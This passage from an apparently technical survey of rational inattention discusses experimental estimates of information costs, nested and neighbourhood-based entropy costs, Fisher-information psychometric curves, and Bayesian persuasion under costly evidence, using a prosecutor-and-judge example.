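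The gap comes from two kinds of subject whose accuracy barely changes with the reward. Subjects with a very low κ are already accurate at a reward of 5 points and have little room to improve, while those with a very high κ are still near chance at 95 points. Separate values of κ can account for both kinds, but a fit with a single κ has to attribute their flat responses to the curvature of the cost.

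Two hypothetical people are enough to produce the effect. Both have mutual information costs, one with κ = 1 and the other with κ = 100. For a reward of 5 points, their accuracies are 0.993 and 0.512, which average 0.753. For 95 points, they are 1.000 and 0.721, which average 0.861. An analyst who fits a single power divergence to these averages would estimate p ≈ −4.1, although p is 1 for both people.

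Ui points out that the pooled estimate is not biased in the usual sense, because it correctly describes the curvature of the average curve. It may predict well how a similar group would respond to a new reward, but it is a poor guide to any one person's cost, which is what the theory is about.

The estimate of −1.1 may be too low for the same reason, since it allows κ to vary between people but not between trials. A subject who concentrates on half the screens and guesses on the rest has two cost scales, and her average response is flatter than either one implies. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that difficulty may also vary between screens, since the balls change position each time, though they expect this variation to be small with 100 balls.

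The estimate also cannot show which family of costs is right, because in a symmetric task with two equally likely states, the Tsallis cost on posteriors has the same form as Csiszár information with the same exponent. Dean and Neligh estimated the Tsallis cost and Ui estimated Csiszár information from the same data on mistakes.

### Measuring the cost without choosing a formula

In *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (2018, published 2020), Caplin, Csaba and colleagues avoid choosing a generator by treating accuracy as the output of a competitive firm. The reward w is the price, and the curve from reward to accuracy is the supply curve. As with any supply curve, the area between it and the price axis is profit, so the cost of reaching accuracy ρ is wρ minus that area.

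Even the four rewards in Dean and Neligh's experiment are enough to put bounds on the cost of accuracy. At 5 points, subjects chose an accuracy of 0.67 when they could have reached 0.71. If they were choosing well, the extra 0.04 must have cost at least 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. At 40 points they chose 0.71, so the same increase cost at most 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points. Adding up the bounds for each step shows that moving from 0.67 to 0.75 cost between 2.6 and 5.0 points per question. The first step, from chance to 0.67, cost at most 0.85 points.

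These bounds hold for the average subject even if every subject has a different cost, because individual supply curves add up to a market supply curve. Pooling subjects therefore doesn't harm the measurement of average cost, but it does distort the curvature.

Testing four reward levels reveals little about the shape of the accuracy curve between them. Dewan and Neligh (2020) used a dot-counting task, also without time pressure, and varied the reward in fine steps. They found both concave and S-shaped responses, and used the data to compare several parametric families of cost functions.

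Because the curves differ in shape, a single power divergence with a common p could fit some subjects' curves but not others'. When a task has more than two possible answers, mutual information and p = −1.1 both predict a curve that starts convex, so a curve that is concave from the start contradicts both. In all three experiments, however, accuracy rises with the reward and stays above chance, which is all that a fully general information cost implies.

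### Three actions in a two-state problem

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments tested whether adding an option can make an existing one more popular, as in Matějka and McKay's example. The states were again 49 and 51 red balls, and 28 subjects faced each problem 75 times. In one problem, they chose between a safe action worth 50 points and a second action worth slightly more in one state and less in the other. The other problem added a third action. The problem that came first varied randomly across subjects.

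| | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50 | 50 |
| Second action | 30 or 40 | 52 or 55 |
| Third action | 100 | 0 |

The third action gives subjects a reason to learn the state, and those who learn that 51 balls are red should take the second action. In that state, subjects took the second action 28 percent of the time without the third action and 56 percent of the time with it. The third action made little difference in the other state, where the second action is a mistake. Random utility models and models in which people receive a signal they cannot adjust both rule out an existing action becoming more common when another is added.

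Bordoli and Iijima also noticed in the published data that 64 percent of subjects in this experiment, and 69 percent in a similar one, used all three actions. They take this as evidence for their Rényi cost, because posterior-separable costs never require a third action when there are two states.

However, the count includes anyone who took each action at least once in 75 trials, so occasional mistakes could raise it. If every subject's best plan used two actions, but on each trial she had a 1.4 percent chance of pressing the third button by mistake, about 65 percent of subjects would use all three. Mistakes that rare would barely change the average frequencies.

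Changing behaviour could have the same effect. A subject might take the safe action for the first twenty screens, decide that counting is worthwhile, and choose between the other two actions from then on. She never uses more than two actions at any point, but her record contains three. If some screens are easier than others, the layout of the balls also becomes part of the state. The problem then has more than two states, and a posterior-separable cost permits more than two actions.

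The rival costs do not easily explain the figure either. In the version where the second action pays 40 or 55, using all three actions is optimal under chi-squared only if κ is between 86.4 and 87.5 points. Below that range she drops the safe action, and above it she drops the second one. Under the Rényi cost with t = 1/2, using all three is also optimal only within a narrow range of cost scales, between 1 and 11 percent wide depending on the version of the experiment. If subjects' costs vary as widely as they do in the two-action experiment, few subjects would fall within such a range.

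So the 64 percent is weak evidence against posterior-separable costs. A subject who often takes all three actions, and keeps doing so late in the session, would be stronger evidence. Bordoli and Iijima also cite a 2022 paper by Tommaso Denti, who derived the full restrictions that posterior-separable costs place on choices and found that Dean and Neligh's data violate them. To address this, Denti proposes a class of costs that includes the Rényi cost.

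Dean and Neligh tested a different prediction by changing the prior. The two states were 47 and 53 red balls, the reward was $10, and 54 subjects faced prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85 for one of the states. Under mutual information, or any other uniformly posterior-separable cost, a subject should keep the posteriors she had at a prior of 0.5 as long as the new prior lies between them. Otherwise, she should acquire no information and always name the likelier state.

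Of the subjects who should have stopped looking, between 27 and 35 percent did, depending on the prior, compared with at most 13 percent of the others. Among those who should have kept their posteriors, only one of six comparisons showed a change significant at the 10 percent level. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison at the highest prior includes only eight people.

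## When some states are harder to tell apart

Judging whether 47 or 53 balls out of 100 are red is easier than judging whether 49 or 51 are. Mutual information and the other Csiszár costs do not capture this difference. Under these costs, a state matters only through its prior probability and its payoffs, so the similarity of two states does not affect the cost of telling them apart.

### A jump at the cutoff

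*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) gives an example in which a screen shows 100 red and blue balls. The number of blue balls is equally likely to be 40, 49, 51 or 60. The decision maker can accept a bet or decline it for a payoff of 0. If she accepts, she wins when most balls are blue and loses the same amount when most are red. Let that amount be 1. Under mutual information with κ = 1, she accepts with probability 0.731 whether 51 or 60 balls are blue.

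Under any Csiszár cost, two screens with the same payoffs have the same multiplier and therefore the same choice probabilities. To behave differently at 51 and 60, she would have to acquire costly information that cannot raise her payoff. Caplin and colleagues call this property *invariance under compression*, because an analyst can merge such states without changing the predictions, and they make it the key axiom in their characterisation of mutual information.

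Psychologists plot the frequency of a response against the strength of a stimulus and call the result a *psychometric function*. If a subject's reward depends only on whether the stimulus is above a cutoff, mutual information predicts a curve that is flat except for a jump at the cutoff. Measured curves rise gradually in an S shape. Walker-Jones also cites experiments by Dean and Neligh in which people judged the majority colour more accurately when the majority was larger.

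The pairwise Kullback–Leibler cost of Pomatto and colleagues can already make similar states harder to tell apart, but Bloedel and colleagues know of no closed form for its conjugate. They propose a cost whose conjugate has one.

### Two prices for two kinds of learning

Their *nested Shannon entropy* sorts the states into nests, which are groups of states that share some feature. Learning which nest the state belongs to has price ζ, and learning about the states within a nest has price η. If nests capture the features that people notice first, ζ should be lower than η.

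A state may belong to more than one nest, so the model starts from a joint prior ν over nests and states. Write ν(i) for the probability of nest i and ν_i for the distribution of states within it. The cost of reaching a posterior p over states is

H(p) = min over μ of ζ D_KL(μ(·) ‖ ν(·)) + η Σ_i μ(i) D_KL(μ_i ‖ ν_i),

where μ is a joint belief over nests and states that agrees with p about the states. The first term measures how far her belief about the nests has moved, and the second how far her beliefs within them have moved. If ζ = η, the two terms add up to mutual information at that price. If ζ is lower than η, the cost is at most mutual information at price η.

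When each state has only one nest, p determines μ, so no minimisation is needed. In one version of the betting example, the states with 49 and 51 blue balls share a nest, the states with 40 and 60 have a nest each, ζ = 0.5 and η = 2. Because the problem is symmetric, she accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ζ)) when 60 balls are blue and 1/(1 + e^(−1/η)) when 51 are.

| Blue balls | 40 | 49 | 51 | 60 |
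|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, κ = 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Nested entropy, ζ = 0.5, η = 2 | 0.119 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.881 |

To tell 40 from 60 she needs only the nest, which is cheap. To tell 49 from 51 she must learn within a nest.

The nested logit cost discussed earlier groups signals into nests, and adding noise to an experiment could raise that cost. The cost here groups states instead, and it respects the Blackwell order because H is a convex function of the posterior.

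### Nested logit with states in place of actions

The conjugate of H is

H*(x) = ζ log Σ_i ν(i) (Σ_θ ν_i(θ) e^(x(θ)/η))^(η/ζ).

The same formula appears in discrete choice economics, in the *generalised nested logit* model of Wen and Koppelman (2001). In nested logit, a traveller might first choose between driving and public transport, and then between the bus and the train. The inner sum measures the overall attractiveness of a nest, such as public transport, and the outer sum compares the nests.

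The slope of H* at a − ℓ gives the posterior at which the decision maker takes action a. Let

V_i = Σ_θ ν_i(θ) e^((a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/η).

The posterior is then a product of two logit formulas, added up over nests:

p_a(θ) = Σ_i [ν(i) V_i^(η/ζ) / Σ_j ν(j) V_j^(η/ζ)] × [ν_i(θ) e^((a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/η) / V_i].

The first bracket is the probability she assigns to nest i when she takes action a, and the second is the probability she assigns to state θ within that nest. The formula describes her beliefs about states, whereas in nested logit it describes choices among actions. Researchers who study discrete choice usually assume that ζ is at least as large as η because this guarantees that a random utility model can produce the choices, but that reason does not apply to beliefs about states.

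Bloedel and colleagues extend the construction to any f-information by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergences with other f-divergences. The conjugate still has the same two layers, so a modeller can, for example, add similarity between states to a chi-squared cost and keep the choice formula.

### When she can learn only the nest

As η grows without limit, learning within nests becomes impossible. She can still learn about the nest at price ζ, and a state now affects her behaviour only through the nests it might belong to. Write ν(i | θ) for the probability of nest i in state θ, and ā(i) for the average payoff of action a in nest i. Then

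P(a | θ) = Σ_i ν(i | θ) Q_i(a), where Q_i(a) = m(a) e^(ā(i)/ζ) / Σ_b m(b) e^(b̄(i)/ζ).

This is a *mixed logit* rule, an average of logit rules with weights that depend on the state. It holds as long as the nests' distributions over states are linearly independent. States with similar weights lead to similar behaviour, because the choice probabilities in two states differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their weights.

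To model a quantity on a line, Bloedel and colleagues create one nest for each state and treat ν(i | θ) as the probability of perceiving state θ as state i. Suppose the number of blue balls is equally likely to be 45, 47, 49, 51, 53 or 55, and the probability of perceiving one screen as another halves with each step between them. With the same bet as before and ζ = 0.2, she accepts as follows.

| Blue balls | 45 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 55 |
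|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, κ = 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Learning only the nest, ζ = 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.788 | 0.862 |

The second curve is S-shaped. Its steps grow from 0.074 to 0.264 in the middle and then shrink again. Bloedel and colleagues give conditions for this shape. The curve rises if the likelihood ratio between a higher and a lower perception increases with the state, so that higher states are more likely to be perceived as higher. It is convex at a given state if an equal mixture of its two neighbours' perception distributions has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the state's own distribution, meaning that the mixture is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. The curve is concave there if the state's own distribution dominates the mixture.

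These last two conditions are sufficient but hard to meet, because mixing the neighbours' perceptions usually spreads them in both directions. With 47 blue balls, she perceives 45 in 21 percent of cases. In an equal mixture of her perceptions at 45 and 49, that share is 30 percent, so the mixture does not dominate, but the curve is still convex at 47.

The model takes her blurred perception as fixed, so no reward can sharpen it. Even if learning the nest were free, she would accept the losing bet at 49 a third of the time, because she perceives 49 as 51 or more that often. An experimenter could test for this limit by raising the reward and checking whether accuracy near the cutoff stops improving.

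### Neighbourhoods and attributes

Hébert and Woodford (2020, published 2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, start from sets of states that are hard to distinguish from each other. Their cost charges for what an experiment reveals inside each of these *neighbourhoods*. With neighbourhoods B_i and prices κ_i, the cost of reaching a posterior p is

Σ_i κ_i p(B_i) D_KL(p_i ‖ π_i),

where p_i and π_i are the posterior and prior within B_i. The cost is uniformly posterior-separable. Apart from that property and some smoothness, Hébert and Woodford derive the formula from three assumptions:

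1. Separating two states from all the others as a pair costs less than separating each one individually if they share a neighbourhood, and exactly as much if they do not.
2. A state in two neighbourhoods costs as much to separate from the rest as two states with one neighbourhood each.
3. Blurring together states that belong to the same neighbourhoods never raises the cost.

If all states form a single neighbourhood, the cost is mutual information. For states on a line, Hébert and Woodford make each adjacent pair a neighbourhood. The cost of a small difference in choice probabilities within a pair is roughly proportional to its square, so one large step costs more than several small ones. On the six screens, with a price of 5 for each pair, the decision maker accepts with probabilities 0.166, 0.226, 0.371, 0.629, 0.774 and 0.834. This is close to the nested curve, but she now chooses the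 smoothness herself. As the price falls towards zero, so do her mistakes, even at 49 and 51.

Walker-Jones (2023), in *Rational inattention with multiple attributes*, develops a third cost, *multi-attribute Shannon entropy*, which lets the attributes of the options differ in how costly they are to learn about. In an example from the 2019 version, an investor chooses between a local firm and a foreign one. Each is equally likely to have a high or a low value, and the values are independent, but the local firm is easier to learn about. If a high value exceeds a low one by 1, the price for the local firm's value is 0.5 and the price for the foreign firm's is 2, the solution is:

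| | Both high | Only local high | Only foreign high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the local firm | 0.670 | 0.770 | 0.230 | 0.330 |

When the firms are equally good, she favours the one she knows more about, and when they are equally bad she avoids it. An analyst who fitted a multinomial logit model would therefore overestimate the local firm's high value and underestimate its low value. The overall choice frequencies would not reveal the error, because she chooses each firm half the time. No Csiszár cost can produce this pattern, because under such a cost the odds between two equally good options are the same at every payoff level. Walker-Jones (2025), in *Foundation and identification of multi-attribute Shannon entropy*, derives the multi-attribute cost from a weaker version of Shannon's axioms and shows how an analyst could recover it from choices between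 pairs of options.

The three costs coincide when the groups form a simple hierarchy. Suppose the neighbourhoods are the whole set of states, at price κ₀, and some groups that do not overlap, at prices κ_i. Learning about the states within group i then has a total price of κ₀ + κ_i, since it also reveals something about the whole set. The resulting cost is nested entropy with ζ = κ₀ and a within-nest price η_i = κ₀ + κ_i for each group, and Bloedel and colleagues show that it is also the multi-attribute cost. In the first betting example, a price of 0.5 on all four screens and a further 1.5 on the pair 49 and 51 gives the same predictions as the nests.

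### Up or down, left or right

When groups overlap, the nested and neighbourhood costs can lead to very different behaviour. Bloedel and colleagues use an example with a dot that appears up or down and left or right, with all four positions equally likely. In each of three tasks, a correct answer earns 1:

- say whether the dot is up or down;
- say whether it is left or right;
- say whether it is on the main diagonal (up and left, or down and right) or off it.

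Each of the three tasks divides the four positions into two pairs, so any cost that treats all positions alike, such as mutual information, predicts the same accuracy in each task. People often find it harder to combine two dimensions than to judge one. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), subjects easily saw which of two rectangles was larger when only the width or only the height differed, but made more mistakes when both differed.

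Let the nests be "up", "down", "left" and "right", each with probability 1/4. Every position then belongs to two nests. With η = 1, the optimal accuracy is:

| ζ | Up or down | Left or right | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.731 |
| 0.25 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.731 |

Lowering the cost of learning about nests does not help the agent tell whether a position is on the diagonal, because every nest contains one position on it and one off it. The accuracy of that judgment is e^(1/η)/(1 + e^(1/η)) for every value of ζ.

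Under the nested cost, she cannot solve the diagonal task by learning "up" at a low price and then "left" at a low price. Once she knows that the dot is up, telling left from right is learning within a nest and has the price η, although it would have had a low price as her only question. The result depends on this rise in price, because someone who could ask both questions in turn, each at its original price, would do well in all three tasks.

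The neighbourhood cost cannot produce this pattern for any choice of neighbourhoods and prices. Any neighbourhood of at least two positions contains both up and down positions or both left and right ones. If it contains both up and down, nearly perfect accuracy in the first task requires its price to be close to zero, because the Kullback–Leibler cost becomes infinitely steep as she approaches certainty. The same argument applies to left and right in the second task. If she is nearly perfect in both tasks, every price must be close to zero, which makes the diagonal easy as well.

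The two costs also treat overlapping groups differently. Suppose she learns only that the dot is up. Under nested entropy, she can attribute all of this information to the nest "up", at a cost of at most ζ log 4, which vanishes as ζ falls to zero. Now suppose the same four groups are neighbourhoods, each with price κ. She has learned nothing about where in "up" the dot is, but she has ruled out one of the two positions in "left" and one of the two in "right". The neighbourhood cost includes both, for a total of 0.69κ.

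### Fisher information and the pendulum

Many quantities, such as brightness or a borrower's chance of repaying a loan, vary continuously. Hébert and Woodford let the states on a line become ever finer, still with adjacent pairs as neighbourhoods. If she accepts with probability g in one state and g + δ in the next, the information within that pair is about δ²/(8g(1 − g)). With the price of each pair proportional to the inverse square of the distance between its states, the total tends to a multiple of

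∫ π(θ) Σ_s P′(s | θ)²/P(s | θ) dθ,

where P′(s | θ) is the rate at which the probability of signal s changes with the state. The sum inside the integral is the *Fisher information*, a standard measure in statistics of how well a signal separates a state from those right next to it.

The choice of divergence does not affect the cost in this limit. Hébert and Woodford also study a version that uses power divergences within each neighbourhood, following Dean and Neligh, who found that these divergences fitted their data better than Kullback–Leibler. All the power divergences lead to the same Fisher-information cost, because the probabilities in adjacent states become nearly equal and the generators coincide there. The better fit must therefore depend on how an analyst divides the line into states.

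The cost is also convenient for estimation. If the decision maker estimates a normally distributed quantity and her loss is the square of her error, her best signal is normal under both Fisher information and mutual information. The signal's cost is proportional to the precision (inverse variance) it adds under Fisher information, but depends on the logarithm of precision under mutual information. As long as she still finds it worthwhile to learn, doubling the price of information raises her remaining variance by 41 percent under Fisher information and 100 percent under mutual information.

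Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, applies the Fisher-information cost to choices between two actions. Let g(t) be the probability of the first action when the stimulus is t, and u(t) its payoff advantage over the second. With a uniform prior on stimuli between 0 and 1, the decision maker maximises

∫ [u(t) g(t) − g′(t)²/(g(t)(1 − g(t)))] dt.

Zhang substitutes g = (1 + sin w)/2, which turns the awkward second term into w′(t)². The optimal w then satisfies

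w″(t) = −¼ u(t) cos w(t), with w′(0) = w′(1) = 0.

A weight on a rigid rod moves in the same way when a horizontal force pushes it and there is no gravity. Here t is time, w is the angle of the rod and u determines the force. The weight must start and end at rest. If the force never changes direction, this is possible only if the rod starts horizontal, where the force doesn't change its angle. The decision maker then takes the same action at every stimulus and learns nothing. If the force changes direction once, the weight can speed up and then slow to rest without turning back, so g rises throughout.

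Under mutual information, g rises only if u rises. If a bet wins 2 just above the cutoff and 1 far above it, she accepts less often far above the cutoff than just above it. Under Fisher information she does not, because lowering her acceptance rate again would raise her information cost and reduce her winnings.

Hébert and Woodford showed that the curve is convex in a lower region and concave in an upper one. Zhang proves that, with a uniform prior and a payoff advantage that increases with the stimulus, any non-constant optimal curve switches from convex to concave exactly once. This result covers the ordinary laboratory task with a fixed reward for a correct answer. Zhang also shows that when gains and losses are symmetric around the cutoff, higher stakes make the curve steeper at the cutoff and raise accuracy at every other stimulus.

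The result suggests a different explanation for *lapses*, the mistakes that remain even when the stimulus is very clear. Psychologists often add these to a fitted curve as errors unrelated to the stimulus. In Zhang's model they arise because a curve that reached 0 and 1 would have to be too steep in between. With the scale above, a decision maker who earns 20 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one still errs about 24 percent of the time at the clearest stimulus. Zhang simulated choices from the model and fitted them with a standard logistic curve that allows for lapses. As the stakes rose from 20 to 160, the estimated lapse rate fell from 0.21 to 0.01 and the estimated sensitivity doubled. A laboratory test would need to vary both the stimulus and the reward, since errors caused by slips of the hand should not fall in this way as the reward rises.

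## Persuasion when information is costly

In the problems so far, the same person chooses the experiment and the action. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a *sender* designs the experiment, and a *receiver* sees the result, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. In a criminal trial, for example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and a judge decides the verdict. Either the sender or the receiver may face a cost of information, and the predictions depend heavily on which one does.

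### Convicting sixty percent

The prosecutor example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose any investigation free of charge, but the law requires him to report its full outcome.

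Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. She would convict 30 percent of defendants if she learned the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that produces evidence of guilt against every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The guilty make up 30 percent of all defendants and these innocent defendants another 30 percent, so evidence of guilt raises the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty to exactly 1/2. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She reaches the right verdict 70 percent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

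Concavification gives this answer. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's posterior is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The smallest concave function above this payoff rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2. The line's height at the prior is 0.6, and it touches the payoff at 0 and 1/2, the two posteriors the prosecutor should produce.

So the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both facts. If some guilty defendants were acquitted, the prosecutor could redesign the investigation to convict them, and if the judge strictly preferred to convict, he could get a few more innocent people convicted too. When evidence is costly, the judge may no longer be certain when she acquits, because conclusive proof of innocence may be expensive. She is still indifferent when she convicts,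 because adding innocent people to the convicted group weakens the evidence and so lowers its cost.

### Why a general cost breaks the method

Concavification needs a payoff for each belief, and Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that there may be no such payoff when information is costly. Two investigations may bring the judge to the same belief at different costs, and the prosecutor's payoff at that belief then depends on the rest of the investigation. Their example is a test of two states that costs the sum of its accuracies in each state, a cost that no measure of uncertainty produces.

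Chi-squared information causes the same difficulty. Its formula adds up one root mean square per signal to get Z, but the cost depends on Z², so the amount one signal adds to the cost depends on the other signals.

Gentzkow and Kamenica make concavification work again by assuming a posterior-separable cost, proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty relative to a fixed reference belief. Each posterior then has its own cost, and the prosecutor concavifies his payoff minus that cost. Their theorem allows any finite number of states and general preferences, but only costs of this form. For other f-informations whose generators grow faster than any linear function, the prosecutor can concavify over likelihood ratios instead, because these determine the judge's posterior.

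### The prosecutor's bill

In their worked case, the cost is κ times the expected fall in entropy from a uniform reference belief. They report that when κ = 2, the best investigation leaves the judge believing the probability of guilt is either 0.15 or 0.5, and she convicts 43 percent of the time. The prosecutor no longer proves anyone innocent because definitive proof costs too much. They also report that when κ = 10, he does not investigate at all.

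The reported posteriors come from the draft's conversion formula, which omits the weight discussed under prior dependence. With the weight included, the lower posterior is 0.13 and the prosecutor wins convictions in 46 percent of cases. He gives up only when κ exceeds 10.2, so at κ = 10 he still wins a conviction in about 1 percent of cases. The draft's qualitative conclusions still hold.

The remaining solutions of this example are our own derivations. They use the actual prior of 0.3 as the reference, as mutual information does. Let μ be the judge's belief when she acquits. Because her beliefs must average to 0.3, she convicts with probability

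(0.3 − μ)/(0.5 − μ).

If the prosecutor raises this probability slightly, he gains 1 per unit. He also has to push μ down to keep the average at 0.3, and the two changes together raise his cost by κ D_KL(½ ‖ μ) per unit, where D_KL compares the two beliefs. At the optimum these are equal:

D_KL(½ ‖ μ) = 1/κ, which gives μ = ½ (1 − √(1 − e^(−2/κ))).

At κ = 1, the judge acquits at a belief in guilt of 0.035 and convicts 57 percent of defendants. At κ = 2, the belief at acquittal is 0.102 and the conviction rate is 50 percent. The formula never gives μ = 0 for a positive κ, so some guilty defendants always go free under the Kullback–Leibler cost.

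For chi-squared it is easier to work with g, the probability of conviction for a guilty defendant. The probability for an innocent one is then 3g/7, which keeps the judge indifferent when she convicts. Total convictions are 0.3g + 0.7 × 3g/7 = 0.6g, and the prosecutor maximises

0.6g − κ(Z² − 1)/2, where Z = √(3/7) g + √(1 − 1.2g + 3g²/7).

At g = 1, where an acquittal proves innocence, the cost rises with g at a rate of 0.335κ and the conviction rate rises at a rate of 0.6. The prosecutor therefore stays at g = 1 as long as κ is below 0.6/0.335, or about 1.79, running the same investigation as when evidence was free and convicting the same 60 percent of defendants. At κ = 2, he lets about one guilty defendant in twenty go free, and the conviction rate falls to 57 percent.

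The difference comes from how much information cost the prosecutor saves by accepting slightly less than certainty. Suppose he relaxes the conclusive investigation so that a guilty defendant goes free with a small probability ε. He loses 0.6ε in convictions. Under chi-squared he saves only 0.335κε, because the generator has a finite slope at a likelihood ratio of zero. Under Kullback–Leibler the slope is infinite and the saving is of order ε log(1/ε), which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough.

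The same calculation for the other two divergences gives these conviction rates, in percent:

| κ | Chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler | Hellinger | Reverse Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 54 | 52 |
| 2 | 57 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The order reverses as evidence becomes expensive. At κ = 10 the investigation rarely points to guilt, and most of its cost comes from making that outcome about 5/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as on average. Chi-squared penalises ratios above 1 most heavily, so the prosecutor gives up investigating first under that cost, at κ = 11.0, compared with 11.5 under Kullback–Leibler and 12.7 under reverse Kullback–Leibler.

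The judge is right 70 percent of the time in every cell of the table. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so the evidence has no value to her, whatever the price of information.

### Who gains when evidence becomes dearer

A higher κ always hurts the sender. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that, for the costs they study, even his payoff before costs cannot rise, because he responds to a costlier signal by cutting back on information that was helping him.

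The receiver may also lose when signals are costly. If her interests are identical to the sender's, anything that hurts him hurts her. But Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case where she gains. She faces two questions and cares mainly about one of them. When signals are free, the sender answers the minor question completely and reveals nothing about the major one. With a small cost, he does best to reveal something about the major question, and she gains more from this than she loses on the minor one.

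If the best signals at two values of κ are unique and different, the one at the higher κ never dominates the other in the Blackwell order, meaning it is never better in every respect. The receiver can therefore gain from a higher κ only because the sender provides a different kind of information.

In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026), the sender is an employer who delegates a decision and can pay for evidence as well as for training or internal controls that bring the employee's preferences closer to the employer's. With two states, two actions and a posterior-separable cost, the employer's best response to each posterior is either to do nothing or to intervene just enough to change the action. Cheap intervention can replace evidence, since the employee then acts well without it. It can also make evidence more valuable when a misaligned employee would otherwise have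 ignored that evidence. A small change in the cost of intervention can therefore change the best experiment abruptly.

An observer sees neither the sender's experiment nor its cost, so the cost has to be inferred from other data. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) shows how to recover it from the sets of options that a principal prefers to leave to a biased agent. Their model of costly persuasion does not require posterior separability, but it does require data on choices between sets of options.

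### A judge who can investigate

Now suppose the prosecutor's evidence is free again, but the judge can order further inquiries at her own expense before she decides. Matysková and Montes (2021) study this game for uniformly posterior-separable costs in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*. They find that an equilibrium always exists in which the receiver, here the judge, learns nothing on her own.

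Under such a cost, once the receiver has run her chosen experiment, she never wants to run another. The sender can therefore work out which posteriors she would reach on her own and induce them directly, at no cost to himself. She takes the same actions as before but no longer bears the cost of learning. The sender's problem is then ordinary persuasion with the extra constraint that he may use only posteriors at which the receiver is willing to act without learning more.

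For entropy costs, these beliefs satisfy the same inequalities that Caplin and colleagues found for consideration sets. Matysková (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, works them out for a seller and a buyer whose payoffs match the judge's. The judge convicts without further inquiry if her belief is at least

e^(1/κ)/(1 + e^(1/κ)),

and acquits without inquiry if it is at most 1/(1 + e^(1/κ)). In between, she investigates.

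At κ = 1 the upper threshold is 0.731. The prosecutor still proves some defendants innocent, but he must now raise the judge's belief in the others' guilt to 0.731 instead of 0.5, so the conviction rate falls to 0.3/0.731, or 41 percent. If he kept his original investigation, the judge would look further into every case that reached her at a belief of 0.5 and convict in half of them, or 30 percent of all cases.

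The judge benefits from being able to investigate, even though she never does. At κ = 1, her verdicts are right 89 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when she cannot investigate. If she relied only on her own investigation, her payoff net of its cost would be just 0.702. The option to investigate helps her even when she would not use it at the prior. At κ = 2, a judge with a belief of 0.3 would acquit without investigating, but the prosecutor still has to raise her belief to 0.622 to keep her from investigating, and convictions fall to 48 percent.

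Matysková and Montes show that lowering the receiver's cost of learning never helps the sender. With two states and two actions, it never hurts the receiver if the sender gains from persuasion. With more actions, it can hurt both.

Their example has two equally likely states, −1 and 1, and five possible actions, the integers from −2 to 2. The receiver wants an action close to twice the state, the sender wants one close to the state itself, and each loses the squared distance between the action and that ideal. The sender wants to inform her about the sign of the state without leading her to choose −2 or 2. If she cannot acquire information herself, he moves her belief in state 1 to either 1/8 or 7/8, the most extreme beliefs at which she is still willing to choose −1 and 1, respectively. Her average loss is then 2.

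If she can learn at an entropy cost with κ = 15, a belief of 7/8 would make her investigate and perhaps choose an extreme action, so the sender moves her belief only as far as 0.844 and her loss rises to 2.25. As κ falls towards 6, he tells her less and less, and her loss reaches about 2.67. When κ is below 6, no belief makes her choose −1 or 1, so he gains nothing by withholding information. He reveals the state and her loss drops to zero. A receiver who can learn at a moderate cost would therefore be better off if she could not learn at all.

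### When pre-emption fails

The result that the sender pre-empts the receiver's learning depends on the form of the receiver's cost. In one counterexample from Matysková and Montes, the cost is posterior-separable but changes with the receiver's belief, so that learning becomes easier once she knows more. If the sender gave her the information she would have bought, she might then buy more. In another, the receiver can buy only a test of fixed accuracy for a fixed fee, and the sender takes advantage of this restriction by leaving her to run the test.

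The result fails in the prosecutor example when the judge's cost is based on chi-squared information. We again derived this ourselves, with κ = 1 and the judge's current belief as the weights in her cost. She convicts without further inquiry at any belief of 0.75 or more, so an investigation that pre-empts her learning gives the prosecutor a conviction rate of 0.3/0.75, or 40 percent. If he stops at 0.72 instead, the judge makes a small inquiry of her own and convicts in 96.5 percent of these cases. Because the prosecutor brings more defendants to this lower belief, the overall conviction rate rises to 40.2 percent.

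When she convicts after her inquiry, her belief is only 0.744. If the prosecutor had given her that belief directly, she would have kept investigating. Under an entropy cost, she would have stopped at exactly the threshold, and he would have had nothing to gain. The effect is small in this example, but it shows that the equilibrium without learning is not a general property of f-information.

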